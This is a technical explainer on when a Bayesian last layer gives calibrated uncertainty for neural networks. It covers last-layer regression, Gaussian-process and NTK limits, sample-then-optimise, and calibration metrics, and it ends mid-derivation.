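# When a Bayesian last layer gives calibrated uncertainty for a neural network: neural tangent kernels and Gaussian-process limits

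## Bayesian regression on the last layer, and what calibrated means

A Bayesian last layer estimates the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions. A network trained for regression ordinarily predicts a number without indicating how far off it might be. The method keeps the trained network up to its last hidden layer and replaces the final linear layer with Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact formula for its own uncertainty. The added computation is roughly that of inverting one matrix. Lázaro-Gredilla and Figueiras-Vidal introduced the idea in 2010 and Snoek and colleagues revived it in 2015, according to *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* by Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022). The method is often called the "neural linear model". In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) list uses in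 reinforcement learning, in Bayesian optimisation (the search for good settings of an expensive experiment) and in active learning, where a program picks the next example to label by how uncertain its prediction is.

All of these uses depend on the variance, and researchers disagree about how far it can be trusted. If the hidden layers are infinitely wide and training changes only the last layer, the result is exactly the posterior of a Gaussian process, a well-studied probability distribution over functions. But real networks have finite width, and training changes every layer. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, conclude from theory and a large set of experiments that a Bayesian treatment of only the last layer does about as well as a treatment of all the weights. According to *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled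 NTK Features* (2026), the last-layer method underestimates the uncertainty because it leaves out the earlier layers' contribution.

### The last-layer model

Take a network with one output. Everything up to the last hidden layer turns an input x into r numbers, the activations φ(x), and the output is a weighted sum of them, f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw. These activations are the last-layer features, and r is the width of the last hidden layer. The last-layer model holds the earlier layers fixed, so that φ is a known function, and makes two Gaussian assumptions about the rest:

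y = φ(x)ᵀw + ε, with w ~ N(0, s²I) and ε ~ N(0, σ²).

The prior variance s² sets the typical size of an output weight before any data arrive. The noise variance σ² measures how much the labels y scatter around the function f.

Now suppose there are N training points. Stack their feature vectors as the rows of an N by r matrix Φ, and their labels in a vector y. By Bayes' rule the log of the posterior density of w is, up to a constant,

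−‖y − Φw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2s²).

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian too, and completing the square gives its mean and covariance. Write λ = σ²/s² for the regularisation constant. The posterior mean of the weights is (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy and their covariance is σ²(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹. The prediction at a new input x is therefore

μ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy,

and its posterior variance is

v(x) = σ² φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x).

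The matrix ΦᵀΦ adds up how strongly the training features point in each direction of feature space. If φ(x) points in a direction shared by many training features, v(x) is small. If φ(x) is orthogonal to every training feature vector, v(x) stays at its prior value, s²‖φ(x)‖², which is the largest value it can take for that φ(x).

In these formulas, the labels y appear in the mean but not in the variance. The mean depends on σ² and s² only through their ratio λ, so multiplying both by the same factor, the overall scale, multiplies every variance by that factor and leaves every prediction unchanged.

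A small case makes both visible. Let the network have a single feature, φ(x) = x, so that the model is a line through the origin with an unknown slope. Take training inputs 1 and 2, σ² = 0.25 and s² = 1. Then λ = 0.25 and ΦᵀΦ = 1 + 4 = 5, and

v(x) = 0.25 x²/5.25 = x²/21.

The variance is 0.048 at x = 1 and 0.429 at x = 3, so the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.65. If the labels are 1 and 2, the fitted slope is 0.952 and the prediction at x = 3 is 2.86. If the labels are 10 and −10, no line through the origin goes near both. The fitted slope is then −1.90 and the line misses the first label by almost 12, but the variance at x = 3 is still 0.429. At x = 0, where there are no data, the variance is zero because every line the model allows passes through the origin.

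### The same variance from a Gaussian process

There is a second way to compute v(x), using only inner products of features. Define the last-layer kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), let K = ΦΦᵀ be the N by N matrix of its values on the training inputs, and let kₓ = Φφ(x) be the vector of its values between x and each of them. Start from the identity

(ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI),

in which both sides equal ΦᵀΦΦᵀ + λΦᵀ. Multiplying by the two inverses gives (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹, and the mean becomes μ(x) = kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y. For the variance, note that

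λ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ = I − (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ΦᵀΦ = I − Φᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹Φ.

Put φ(x) on both sides, multiply by s², and use σ² = λs²:

v(x) = s²[k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹kₓ].

In the example, k(3, 3) = 9 and the subtracted term is 8.571, which leaves a variance of 0.429, as before. In this form, the variance is the prior variance at x minus the reduction from the training inputs.

The two forms give identical results but require very different amounts of computation. With 1,000 last-layer units and a million training points, the first inverts a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and the second a million by million matrix. *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization* (Grosse, 2021) notes that most exact kernel methods become impractical beyond a few thousand data points. The last-layer model needs little computation because it can use the r by r form.

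The second form shows that the model is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a covariance function, or kernel, specify it completely. The last-layer model is a Gaussian process because f(x) is linear in the Gaussian weights w. Its mean function is zero and its covariance function is s²k(x, x′). Conditioning this process on N noisy labels gives exactly the μ(x) and v(x) above. *Regression*, the second chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), gives the full derivation, starting both from a distribution over weights and from a distribution over functions.

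So a last-layer model of any width is exactly a Gaussian-process regression, and changing the width changes the kernel. With r features, the prior covers only an r-dimensional family of functions, so little uncertainty remains once the data have determined those r directions. The variances at the N training inputs always sum to less than σ²r. In the example they sum to 5/21 ≈ 0.24, and the bound is 0.25. Gaussian processes in general have no such bound, because a kernel can have infinitely many features. Another candidate is the neural tangent kernel, whose features are the gradients of the output with respect to all the weights.

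The mean also has a derivation with no probability in it. Kernel ridge regression picks the function f that minimises

Σᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ grows as the function gets rougher in the sense that the kernel k defines. For the last-layer kernel this amounts to minimising ‖y − Φw‖² + λ‖w‖² over the output weights, which is ordinary training of the last layer with weight decay. It is also the log posterior from above multiplied by −2σ², so the minimiser and the posterior mean coincide. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, trace the equivalence back to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. In practice it means that a last layer trained to convergence with the right weight decay already gives the Gaussian-process mean, and the Bayesian treatment adds only the variance.

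Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior variance also has a non-probabilistic interpretation. The sum of this variance and the noise variance equals the square of the worst error that kernel ridge regression can make at x, over all functions of norm one in a space that contains both the signal and the noise. The variance therefore has a meaning even for someone who doubts the prior, but "norm one" is an assumption about how large and how rough the function is, and it is open to similar doubt.

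The meaning of λ differs between papers. Wilson and colleagues use it for the prior precision 1/s² and write τ for the noise variance, so the λ used here equals their λτ. Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared error over the data, so their λ equals σ²/N.

### The marginal likelihood

Under the model the training labels are themselves jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance s²K + σ²I. The density that this Gaussian assigns to the labels actually observed is the marginal likelihood:

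log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(s²K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(s²K + σ²I) − (N/2) log 2π.

The negative of the log marginal likelihood is the free energy. The first term gets worse as the labels become less typical of the prior. The second gets worse as the model spreads its probability over a larger range of possible labels, so a model can't score well just by making many labels possible. The determinant can also be computed from an r by r matrix, since det(K + λI) = λᴺ⁻ʳ det(ΦᵀΦ + λI).

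Unlike the variance, the marginal likelihood p(y) depends on the labels. In the example, log p(y) is −2.45 for the labels 1 and 2, and about −364 for 10 and −10. Because p(y) factors into the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on, it scores the model's predictions, including their error bars, on points not yet used. For this reason many people set σ² and s² by maximising p(y), and Wilson and colleagues use the free energy to compare kernels.

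### Uncertainty about the function, and noise in the labels

The posterior variance v(x) concerns the function value f(x). A new label at x also carries noise, and its predictive variance is

u(x) = v(x) + σ².

Adding a hundred more training points at x = 1 to the example reduces v(3) from 0.429 to 0.021, but u(3) can never go below 0.25. The literature calls v epistemic uncertainty and σ² aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that this split is a modelling convention, since the same scatter may count as noise under one choice of features and as ignorance under another. If a last-layer model's features can't express the true function, fitting σ² to the data will tend to count the misfit as noise.

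Outside simulations, we observe only labels, not f(x), so a test on held-out data checks u(x) directly and v(x) only indirectly. Suppose the correct value of v in the example were twice what the formula gives. The correct interval for a label would then be 8% wider at x = 1, which would take a large test set to detect, and 28% wider at x = 3. Near the training data, such tests mostly check the noise variance, so a wrong posterior variance can easily pass them.

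### Measures of calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated uncertainty agrees with the observed error. The literature has several ways of turning that into a number.

Interval coverage is the most direct measure of calibration. For a Gaussian prediction, the 90% interval for a label is μ(x) ± 1.645√u(x), which is 2.86 ± 1.36 at x = 3 in the example with labels 1 and 2. Coverage is the fraction of test labels that fall inside their intervals, and it should be 0.9. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident, and higher coverage means it is conservative. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) treats being conservative as the less serious error. Because coverage is an average, it can be exactly 0.9 even when the intervals are too wide on half the inputs and too narrow on the other half.

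The Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores each test label by

½ log(2πu(x)) + (y − μ(x))²/(2u(x)),

and averages over the test set. Too small a variance inflates the second term and too large a one inflates the first, and for a group of inputs with a common variance the score is lowest when u equals their mean squared error. The NLL also improves when the mean gets more accurate, so a better NLL doesn't by itself show better error bars.

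Expected calibration error (ECE) comes from classification, where it is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. The usual regression version averages the absolute gap between nominal and actual coverage over many nominal levels (50%, 80%, 90% and so on). Like coverage itself, it has the weakness that a model with the same variance for every input can get a perfect score of zero. A stricter variant, the expected normalised calibration error, groups test points by predicted standard deviation and compares the predicted spread with the root mean squared error in each group. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) found this variant to be one of the two most dependable measures they tested. Their main finding was that calibration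 measures often gave conflicting results on the same predictions, which lets researchers pick whichever measure favours their method.

A good ranking score is a weaker requirement than calibration. The most common ranking score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given one set of inputs that resemble the training data and another set that don't, AUROC is the probability that a random input from the second set has higher uncertainty than a random input from the first. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

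AUROC computed from predictive variances doesn't depend on their overall scale. Multiplying σ² and s² by four doubles the width of every interval, which will generally change coverage, NLL and calibration error, but it leaves the order of the variances unchanged, and AUROC depends only on that order. A method can therefore have an excellent AUROC with variances a hundred times too small. Accuracy doesn't depend on the scale either. In classification, the score is often the entropy of the class probabilities, which is a nonlinear function of the variance, so a change of scale can alter the order somewhat.

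Conversely, *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* reports that networks trained to output their own variance gave uncertainties that were well calibrated by the normalised error but did poorly on two measures of how they carried over to unfamiliar molecules. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise warn that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour once the data shift.

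Settings can affect the error bars more than the predictions. Ober and Rasmussen tested last-layer models on standard small regression datasets, using networks with 50 units per hidden layer, and then replaced the tuned settings with values that a practitioner might guess. For every two-layer variant, the test log-likelihood got significantly worse on at least one dataset, while the squared error worsened less. They had tuned training settings such as learning rates as well as the variances, so the scale alone can't explain the worse results.

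### Two questions in one

A last-layer variance can be judged against a reference Gaussian process or against data. The first comparison checks whether it matches the variance of a Gaussian process regarded as the proper target, such as the infinite-width limit of the same network. This comparison uses linear algebra and limit theorems, not test labels. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* describes the last-layer variance as an underestimate relative to the Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel. A variance smaller than that one may or may not be too small for the data.

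The other question is whether the target is itself calibrated for the data at hand. It is calibrated if the true function is a random draw from the prior and the noise has variance σ². The posterior is then, by definition, the distribution of f(x) given the labels, so a 90% interval contains f(x) with probability exactly 0.9. Calibration is not guaranteed without these assumptions.

Rasmussen and Williams show in *Regression* how much the uncertainty depends on the assumed kernel. They draw data from a Gaussian process whose functions vary over a distance of about 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then fit the data with kernels that assume the wrong distance, setting the remaining constants by marginal likelihood. With an assumed distance of 0.3, the fitted noise drops to 0.00005 and the error bars widen sharply between data points. With a distance of 3, the fitted noise rises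 to 0.89 and the fit is a slowly varying curve with what looks like heavy noise around it. All of these are exact Gaussian-process posteriors for the same data, but their uncertainties differ greatly. The features in a last-layer model play the same role as that distance, since they determine which functions are plausible under the prior.

Matching a Gaussian process posterior is neither necessary nor sufficient for calibrated intervals. The one-feature model with labels 10 and −10 matches its Gaussian process exactly, but its first training label lies about 22 predictive standard deviations from the fitted line. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from the errors on held-out data, achieves its nominal coverage on average around any predictor without a posterior, as long as new data resemble the held-out set.

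## The case for an exact match: a very wide network with only its last layer trained

A Bayesian last layer agrees exactly with its reference Gaussian process if the network's hidden layers are infinitely wide and keep their random initial weights while gradient descent trains only the output layer. Networks trained this way from different random initializations make different predictions, and the variance of those predictions equals the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a known kernel. This result relies on a fact about random networks and a fact about linear regression, and only the first requires infinite width.

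### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

Take a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of r rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Unit j computes hⱼ(x) = max(0, uⱼ(x)), where uⱼ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. Draw these weights independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance a/d, and the biases from one with variance b. The output is

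f(x) = (1/√r) Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(x), with wⱼ ~ N(0, s²).

The factor 1/√r keeps the magnitude of the output constant as the layer widens. From here on, the features include this factor, so φ(x) = (h₁(x), …, hᵣ(x))/√r.

In the 1990s, Radford Neal found that the network's output converges to a Gaussian process as r grows, as Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) recount in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*. The terms wⱼhⱼ(x) are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem their scaled sum becomes Gaussian. The outputs at any finite list of inputs become jointly Gaussian for the same reason, which makes the limit a Gaussian process.

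The argument is shorter with Gaussian output weights, because for fixed features f is already a Gaussian process with covariance s²k(x, x′) at any width. The kernel k(x, x′) = (1/r) Σⱼ hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′) is an average of r independent terms, so as r grows it converges to its expected value K(x, x′), the NNGP kernel. Large width therefore only removes the kernel's dependence on the random draw of the hidden weights. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) applies this argument to every layer of a deep network.

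For ReLUs the expected value has a closed form. Let q(x, x′) = b + a x·x′/d, which is the covariance of uⱼ(x) and uⱼ(x′), and let θ be the angle with cos θ = q(x, x′)/√(q(x, x)q(x′, x′)). Then

K(x, x′) = (1/2π) √(q(x, x)q(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

Suppose a = 2 and b = 0, and take two perpendicular inputs with squared length d. Then q is 2 for each input paired with itself and 0 for the two inputs paired with each other, so K(x, x) = 1 and K(x, x′) = 1/π ≈ 0.318. With 100 units, k(x, x′) varies around 0.318 with a standard deviation of 0.095. With 10,000 units, the standard deviation falls to 0.0095.

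A second hidden layer repeats the step, with b + aK(x, x′) in place of q(x, x′). In the example, the kernel value rises from 0.318 after one layer to 0.494 after two and 0.605 after three, so depth makes different inputs look more alike. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that a very deep kernel can fail to distinguish between inputs at all, and that accuracy then drops towards chance.

The proof is harder for networks with several hidden layers, because the units in a later layer all take the same finite set of random features as input and so are not independent. Lee, Bahri and colleagues avoid this by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Matthews and colleagues prove the limit with all widths growing together, each at any rate. Their proof requires a continuous activation function that grows at most linearly, as the usual ones do.

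The same limit holds when the weights of every layer have a Gaussian prior. The posterior over outputs depends on the weight prior only through the distribution it implies for the outputs at the training and test inputs. If that distribution tends to a Gaussian process, so does the posterior. So at infinite width, full Bayesian inference over all layers gives the same error bars as Bayesian regression on the last layer alone.

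Matthews and colleagues checked this on networks with three hidden layers of only 50 units, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow but dependable way to sample a posterior. The networks and the Gaussian process agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On one of the five, with 100 data points, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. On the sixth dataset, which relates the shape of a yacht's hull to its drag, the finite network had the better test log-likelihood.

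### Training only the output layer

The random hidden layers stay frozen, and gradient descent trains only the output weights w on ½‖y − Φw‖², starting from a random w₀. As in the previous section, the matrix K and the vector kₓ hold values of the network's own kernel k, which tends to the NNGP kernel as the width grows. We write f₀(x) for the network's output before training and f₀ for the vector of those outputs at the training inputs.

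The model is linear in w at every width, so we can solve the training exactly. With a small learning rate η the weights follow

dw/dt = ηΦᵀ(y − Φw).

Multiplying by Φ gives an equation for the vector of training outputs fₜ = Φwₜ, namely dfₜ/dt = ηK(y − fₜ). Its solution is

y − fₜ = exp(−ηKt)(y − f₀).

Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ, the error shrinks like e^(−ηκt). Putting this back into the equation for w and integrating, we get wₜ = w₀ + ΦᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−ηKt))(y − f₀). Multiplying by φ(x)ᵀ gives the output at any input, and as t grows the exponential vanishes and leaves

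f∞(x) = f₀(x) + kₓᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀).

Gradient descent in discrete steps has the same limit if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K. The formula also needs K to be invertible, which requires at least as many features as training points.

The trained network is its random starting function plus a correction that makes it fit the training labels exactly. In the example, with one hidden layer and one training point x₁ perpendicular to x, the correction on x is 0.318 times the change on x₁ in the wide limit. If a network starts at −0.4 on x₁ and 0.7 on x, and the label of x₁ is 1, its output on x after training is 0.7 + 0.318 × 1.4 ≈ 1.15.

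The spread over random starts follows directly. Split the formula into kₓᵀK⁻¹y, which is the same in every run, and f₀(x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹f₀, which is random with mean zero. The starting function has covariance s²k, so the variance of the random part is

s²[k(x, x) − 2kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ + kₓᵀK⁻¹KK⁻¹kₓ] = s²[k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ].

This is the posterior variance v(x) with λ = 0 (labels without noise), and the mean matches too. In the example with s² = 1, the variance at x is 1 − 0.318² = 0.90. With three hidden layers, the same single data point would give 1 − 0.605² = 0.63.

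Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove this for infinitely wide networks of any depth and follow the distribution throughout training. It starts as the Gaussian-process prior and ends as the posterior, but in between it is generally not the posterior for any noise level. When e^(−ηκt) = ½, the mean along that eigenvector has moved halfway to the labels, while the variance has already fallen by three quarters. In an exact posterior those two fractions are equal, so an ensemble that stops training early has too little spread for how far its mean has moved.

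If gradient descent trains the earlier layers too, the network's outputs in the wide limit follow a different Gaussian distribution. Lee, Xiao and their colleagues show that this distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

### Adding label noise

Real labels are noisy, and a network that fits them exactly samples the wrong posterior. A small change to the training objective corrects this. For each run, draw starting weights w₀ from the prior N(0, s²I) and a vector e of artificial noise from N(0, σ²I). Then minimise

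‖y + e − Φw‖² + λ‖w − w₀‖².

The run fits perturbed labels and penalizes the distance between the weights and their random initial values, whereas ordinary weight decay would pull the weights towards zero.

Each minimiser is an exact draw from the posterior. To prove it, write M = ΦᵀΦ + λI and set the gradient to zero, which gives

w* = M⁻¹(Φᵀy + Φᵀe + λw₀).

This is linear in the Gaussian vectors e and w₀, so w* is Gaussian. Its mean is M⁻¹Φᵀy, which is the posterior mean. Its covariance is

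M⁻¹(σ²ΦᵀΦ + λ²s²I)M⁻¹.

Since λs² = σ², the bracket equals σ²(ΦᵀΦ + λI) = σ²M, and the covariance reduces to σ²M⁻¹, the posterior covariance. A Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance, so the two distributions are the same. The proof takes no limit, so it holds even for a layer with three units.

The name sample-then-optimise comes from a paper that Alexander Matthews, Jiri Hron, Richard Turner and Zoubin Ghahramani presented at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. That paper seems to have covered only noiseless labels, judging by *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024). In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh credit the version for noisy labels to Osband and colleagues, who developed it for reinforcement learning. He and colleagues also trace related ideas back to astrophysics.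 *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020) also derives the covariance result for linear models.

The recipe isn't needed in practice for a last layer of ordinary size, because the r by r matrix gives the variance directly. It helps when there are too many features to do this. The 2024 work on scalable inference does the minimisation by stochastic gradient descent, and *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors Using Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that predictions are often accurate even when the descent does not converge quickly to the optimum.

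### What the width is for

The training dynamics and the noise recipe don't depend on the width, except that the network needs enough features to fit noiseless labels. Repeating the recipe on one network with fixed hidden layers, using new output weights and new artificial noise each time, gives samples from the posterior of a last-layer model on that network's features. That posterior can be poor, because 100 random features may suit the problem badly and the model's uncertainty doesn't account for this.

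Suppose instead that each run also draws new hidden weights, as happens when people train an ensemble from scratch. Then every run samples a different posterior. If vφ(x) and μφ(x) are the posterior variance and mean for one draw of the features, the variance across the ensemble is

E[vφ(x)] + Var[μφ(x)],

with both taken over the random features. The second term is disagreement between networks that happened to get different features, and no single last-layer model contains it. As the width grows, all draws of the features give the same kernel, the second term goes to zero and the ensemble becomes a set of samples from one posterior. How fast that happens is a question about finite width, which a later section takes up.

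A single training run doesn't give error bars, because one sample from the posterior doesn't show how much samples vary. The standard deviation estimated from five runs has a relative error of about 35%, and the estimate from a hundred runs has an error of about 7%. Training with ordinary weight decay and unperturbed labels gives only the posterior mean, not a sample.

### Whether the limit is itself calibrated

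The match is with a particular Gaussian process, which is calibrated if the true function is typical of those computed by wide random networks with the chosen depth and variances. This is a strong assumption. The kernel of a fully connected network depends on two input vectors only through their lengths and the angle between them, so the prior treats all directions of the input space alike. For example, it doesn't favour a function of one of six input variables over a rotated version that depends on all six. The labels can't change this, because fitting to them changes only a few constants in the kernel.

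The first evidence was encouraging, but it concerned only how the predicted variances ranked the test images. Lee and Bahri's group applied the infinite-width Gaussian process to two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), treating the class labels as numbers to predict. They sorted the test images by predicted variance, averaged the variance and the actual squared error in groups of 100, and found that the two averages were highly correlated. Correlation, like AUROC, doesn't depend on overall scale, so this result doesn't show that the variances were the right size.

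Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, ran the first extensive test of calibration. For regression they used eight small datasets from the UCI benchmark repository, with 20 random splits each. They chose the depth, activation function, weight variances and noise level on validation data. Their comparison included deep ensembles (several networks trained from different initializations), two approximate Bayesian methods, and a Gaussian process with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard smooth kernel not derived from a neural network.

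The infinite-width network had the lowest squared error, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets, and the best NLL on two. The NLL also rewards accuracy, so the table compares Adlam and colleagues' figures for this network with the NLL of a much simpler error bar. If every test point had the same variance, set in hindsight to the mean squared error, the NLL would be about log(RMSE) + 1.42, where RMSE is the root mean squared error. The table omits the eighth dataset, on ship propulsion, because its RMSE rounds to zero.

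| Dataset | RMSE | NLL | NLL with one fixed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.07 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Concrete strength | 5.25 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.07 | −1.15 | −1.24 |
| Power plant | 3.61 | 2.77 | 2.70 |
| Red wine quality | 0.57 | −0.98 | 0.86 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.53 |

Lower NLL is better, and the fixed variance scores lower on six of the seven datasets. It is chosen with hindsight, but it is the same for every input, so a variance that rises and falls with the real error should beat it. The deep ensembles do beat their own fixed-variance score on all seven datasets, probably in part because their members also predict a noise level for each input. The wine NLL, by contrast, is so low that it requires tiny variances at many test points. Repeated rows in the wine data would explain this, because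 a nearly noiseless model can predict them almost exactly from their copies in the training set.

On the yacht data, the infinite-width network predicted more accurately than the RBF process (RMSE 0.41 against 0.60) but had a worse NLL (1.07 against 0.49), so the problem must be its variances. Matthews and colleagues also found the infinite network worse than the finite one on this dataset. The tuning may be partly responsible. Adlam and colleagues searched 20 noise levels across ten orders of magnitude but tried only three variances for the output weights (1, 2 and 4), which left little room to set the overall scale. They did not report how often the intervals contained the true values.

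The infinite-width formulas may do better at predicting how much trained networks differ from one another. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) trained 150 networks with 30 units per hidden layer at each of several training-set sizes, on MNIST, CIFAR and a particle-physics problem. The standard deviation of the test loss across networks, divided by the mean test loss, was of the same order of magnitude as the infinite-width prediction. However, they trained every layer, not just the last, and even a correct prediction of the spread between networks would not rule out all of them being wrong in the same direction.

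The 2020 results on classification look much better. Adlam and colleagues passed the Gaussian process through a softmax, which turns a network's outputs into class probabilities, and sampled the posterior on CIFAR-10. They compared it with ordinary finite networks that had the same depth, activation function and starting variances. The fully connected process had an ECE of 0.072, against 0.209 for the matching network. For the convolutional versions, which are built for images, the ECE was 0.031 against 0.283. Tuning the convolutional network separately made it more accurate than the process (63.2% against 60.9%) but left its ECE at 0.265. Under heavy artificial fog, the ECE rose to 0.134 for the process and 0.472 for the separately tuned network.

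The baseline in that comparison was a single trained network with no correction to its confidence, and such networks are often overconfident. Adlam and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the finite network was trained. Another of their experiments suggests that much of the improvement in calibration comes from using Gaussian processes in general. They treated CIFAR-10 as regression and tested on corrupted images, where the median ECE was 0.039 for the fully connected infinite network, 0.046 for the convolutional one and 0.052 for the plain RBF kernel. The convolutional kernel's clear advantage over RBF was in accuracy, with a median of 65.9% against 56.6%.

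Their last experiment is the closest to how people use a Bayesian last layer. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and put a Gaussian process with an infinite-width kernel on top of its features. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the median ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.160 for an ordinary trained head on the same features, 0.154 for an ensemble of such heads, and 0.028 for an ensemble with two further corrections. An RBF kernel on those features did about as well as the infinite-width one. After they fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10, the network alone had a lower median ECE (0.015) than the Gaussian process on its features (0.022).

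## The case for counting every layer: the neural tangent kernel

A Bayesian last layer matches a Gaussian process exactly only when the hidden layers are frozen, and few people train networks that way. When gradient descent trains every weight, the earlier weights are uncertain too, and a last-layer model leaves out that uncertainty. The argument for including it starts from the neural tangent kernel, which governs training when every layer is trained.

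### Training every layer of a linearised network

Collect all the weights before the output layer in a vector c of length m, and let ψ(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to c at the random starting point. The gradient with respect to the output weights w is just φ(x), because the output is linear in w. The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion in both:

f(x) = f₀(x) + φ(x)ᵀ(w − w₀) + ψ(x)ᵀ(c − c₀).

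This function is nonlinear in x but linear in the weights, and φ and ψ keep their initial values throughout training.

Let Ψ be the N by m matrix whose rows are the vectors ψ at the training inputs. Gradient descent on ½‖y − f‖², where f is the vector of training outputs, moves the weights according to

dw/dt = ηΦᵀ(y − f) and dc/dt = ηΨᵀ(y − f).

Multiplying the first equation by φ(x)ᵀ and the second by ψ(x)ᵀ, and adding them, gives the change in the output at any x:

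df(x)/dt = ηΘₓᵀ(y − f).

Here Θₓ holds the values, between x and each training input, of the neural tangent kernel

Θ(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) + ψ(x)·ψ(x′).

The first term is the last-layer kernel k. Write H for the second, which is the contribution of the earlier layers. Training every layer therefore obeys the same equation as training only the last one, with k + H in place of k. The solution has the same form too. After convergence,

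f∞(x) = f₀(x) + ΘₓᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀),

where Θ without arguments is the N by N matrix of kernel values on the training inputs.

In a real network φ and ψ change as the weights move, so the equation is only approximate. He and colleagues recount how Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler removed this obstacle in 2018. As the hidden layers widen, Θ tends to a fixed function that depends only on the architecture and the starting variances, and it stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and their colleagues then showed that the infinitely wide network and its linearisation agree at every moment of training. (How wide a finite network must be for this to hold approximately is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

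The result assumes that every weight starts as a standard normal variable and that the network multiplies it by a fixed factor such as 1/√r. A larger factor on one layer means larger gradients for that layer, so the relative size of H and k depends on this convention. The meaning of "the same prior variance for every weight" depends on it too.

### Why an ordinary ensemble is not a posterior

Suppose we train every layer of many very wide networks, each from a different random start, until they fit noiseless labels exactly. By the formula for f∞(x), their average prediction is ΘₓᵀΘ⁻¹y, which is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ.

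The spread comes from the remaining part, f₀(x) − ΘₓᵀΘ⁻¹f₀, and here the kernels no longer agree. The starting function f₀ has covariance K, the infinite-width limit of k, because its randomness is that of a weighted sum of last-layer features. The variance across the ensemble is therefore

K(x, x) − 2ΘₓᵀΘ⁻¹Kₓ + ΘₓᵀΘ⁻¹KΘ⁻¹Θₓ.

If Θ were a multiple of K, the last two terms would combine and leave an ordinary posterior variance. In an actual network with trainable hidden layers, Θ is not a multiple of K, so the ensemble has the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, but its variance starts from the prior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel K.

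The random part is the error from predicting f₀(x) from the values of f₀ at the training inputs, using the coefficients Θ⁻¹Θₓ. The ensemble's variance is the mean square of that error. For a function with covariance K, the coefficients that minimize the mean squared error are K⁻¹Kₓ, and the minimum is exactly the last-layer posterior variance. In the wide limit, an ensemble of fully trained networks therefore has at least as much variance as the last-layer model.

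### Adding the missing randomness

He and colleagues trace the mismatch to the starting function. Training moves the earlier weights, which contribute H to the kernel, but the starting function contains no matching random term with covariance H. Their repair is to add one. For each network they draw a fresh set of earlier-layer weights c*, independent of the starting weights, and define

δ(x) = ψ(x)ᵀc*.

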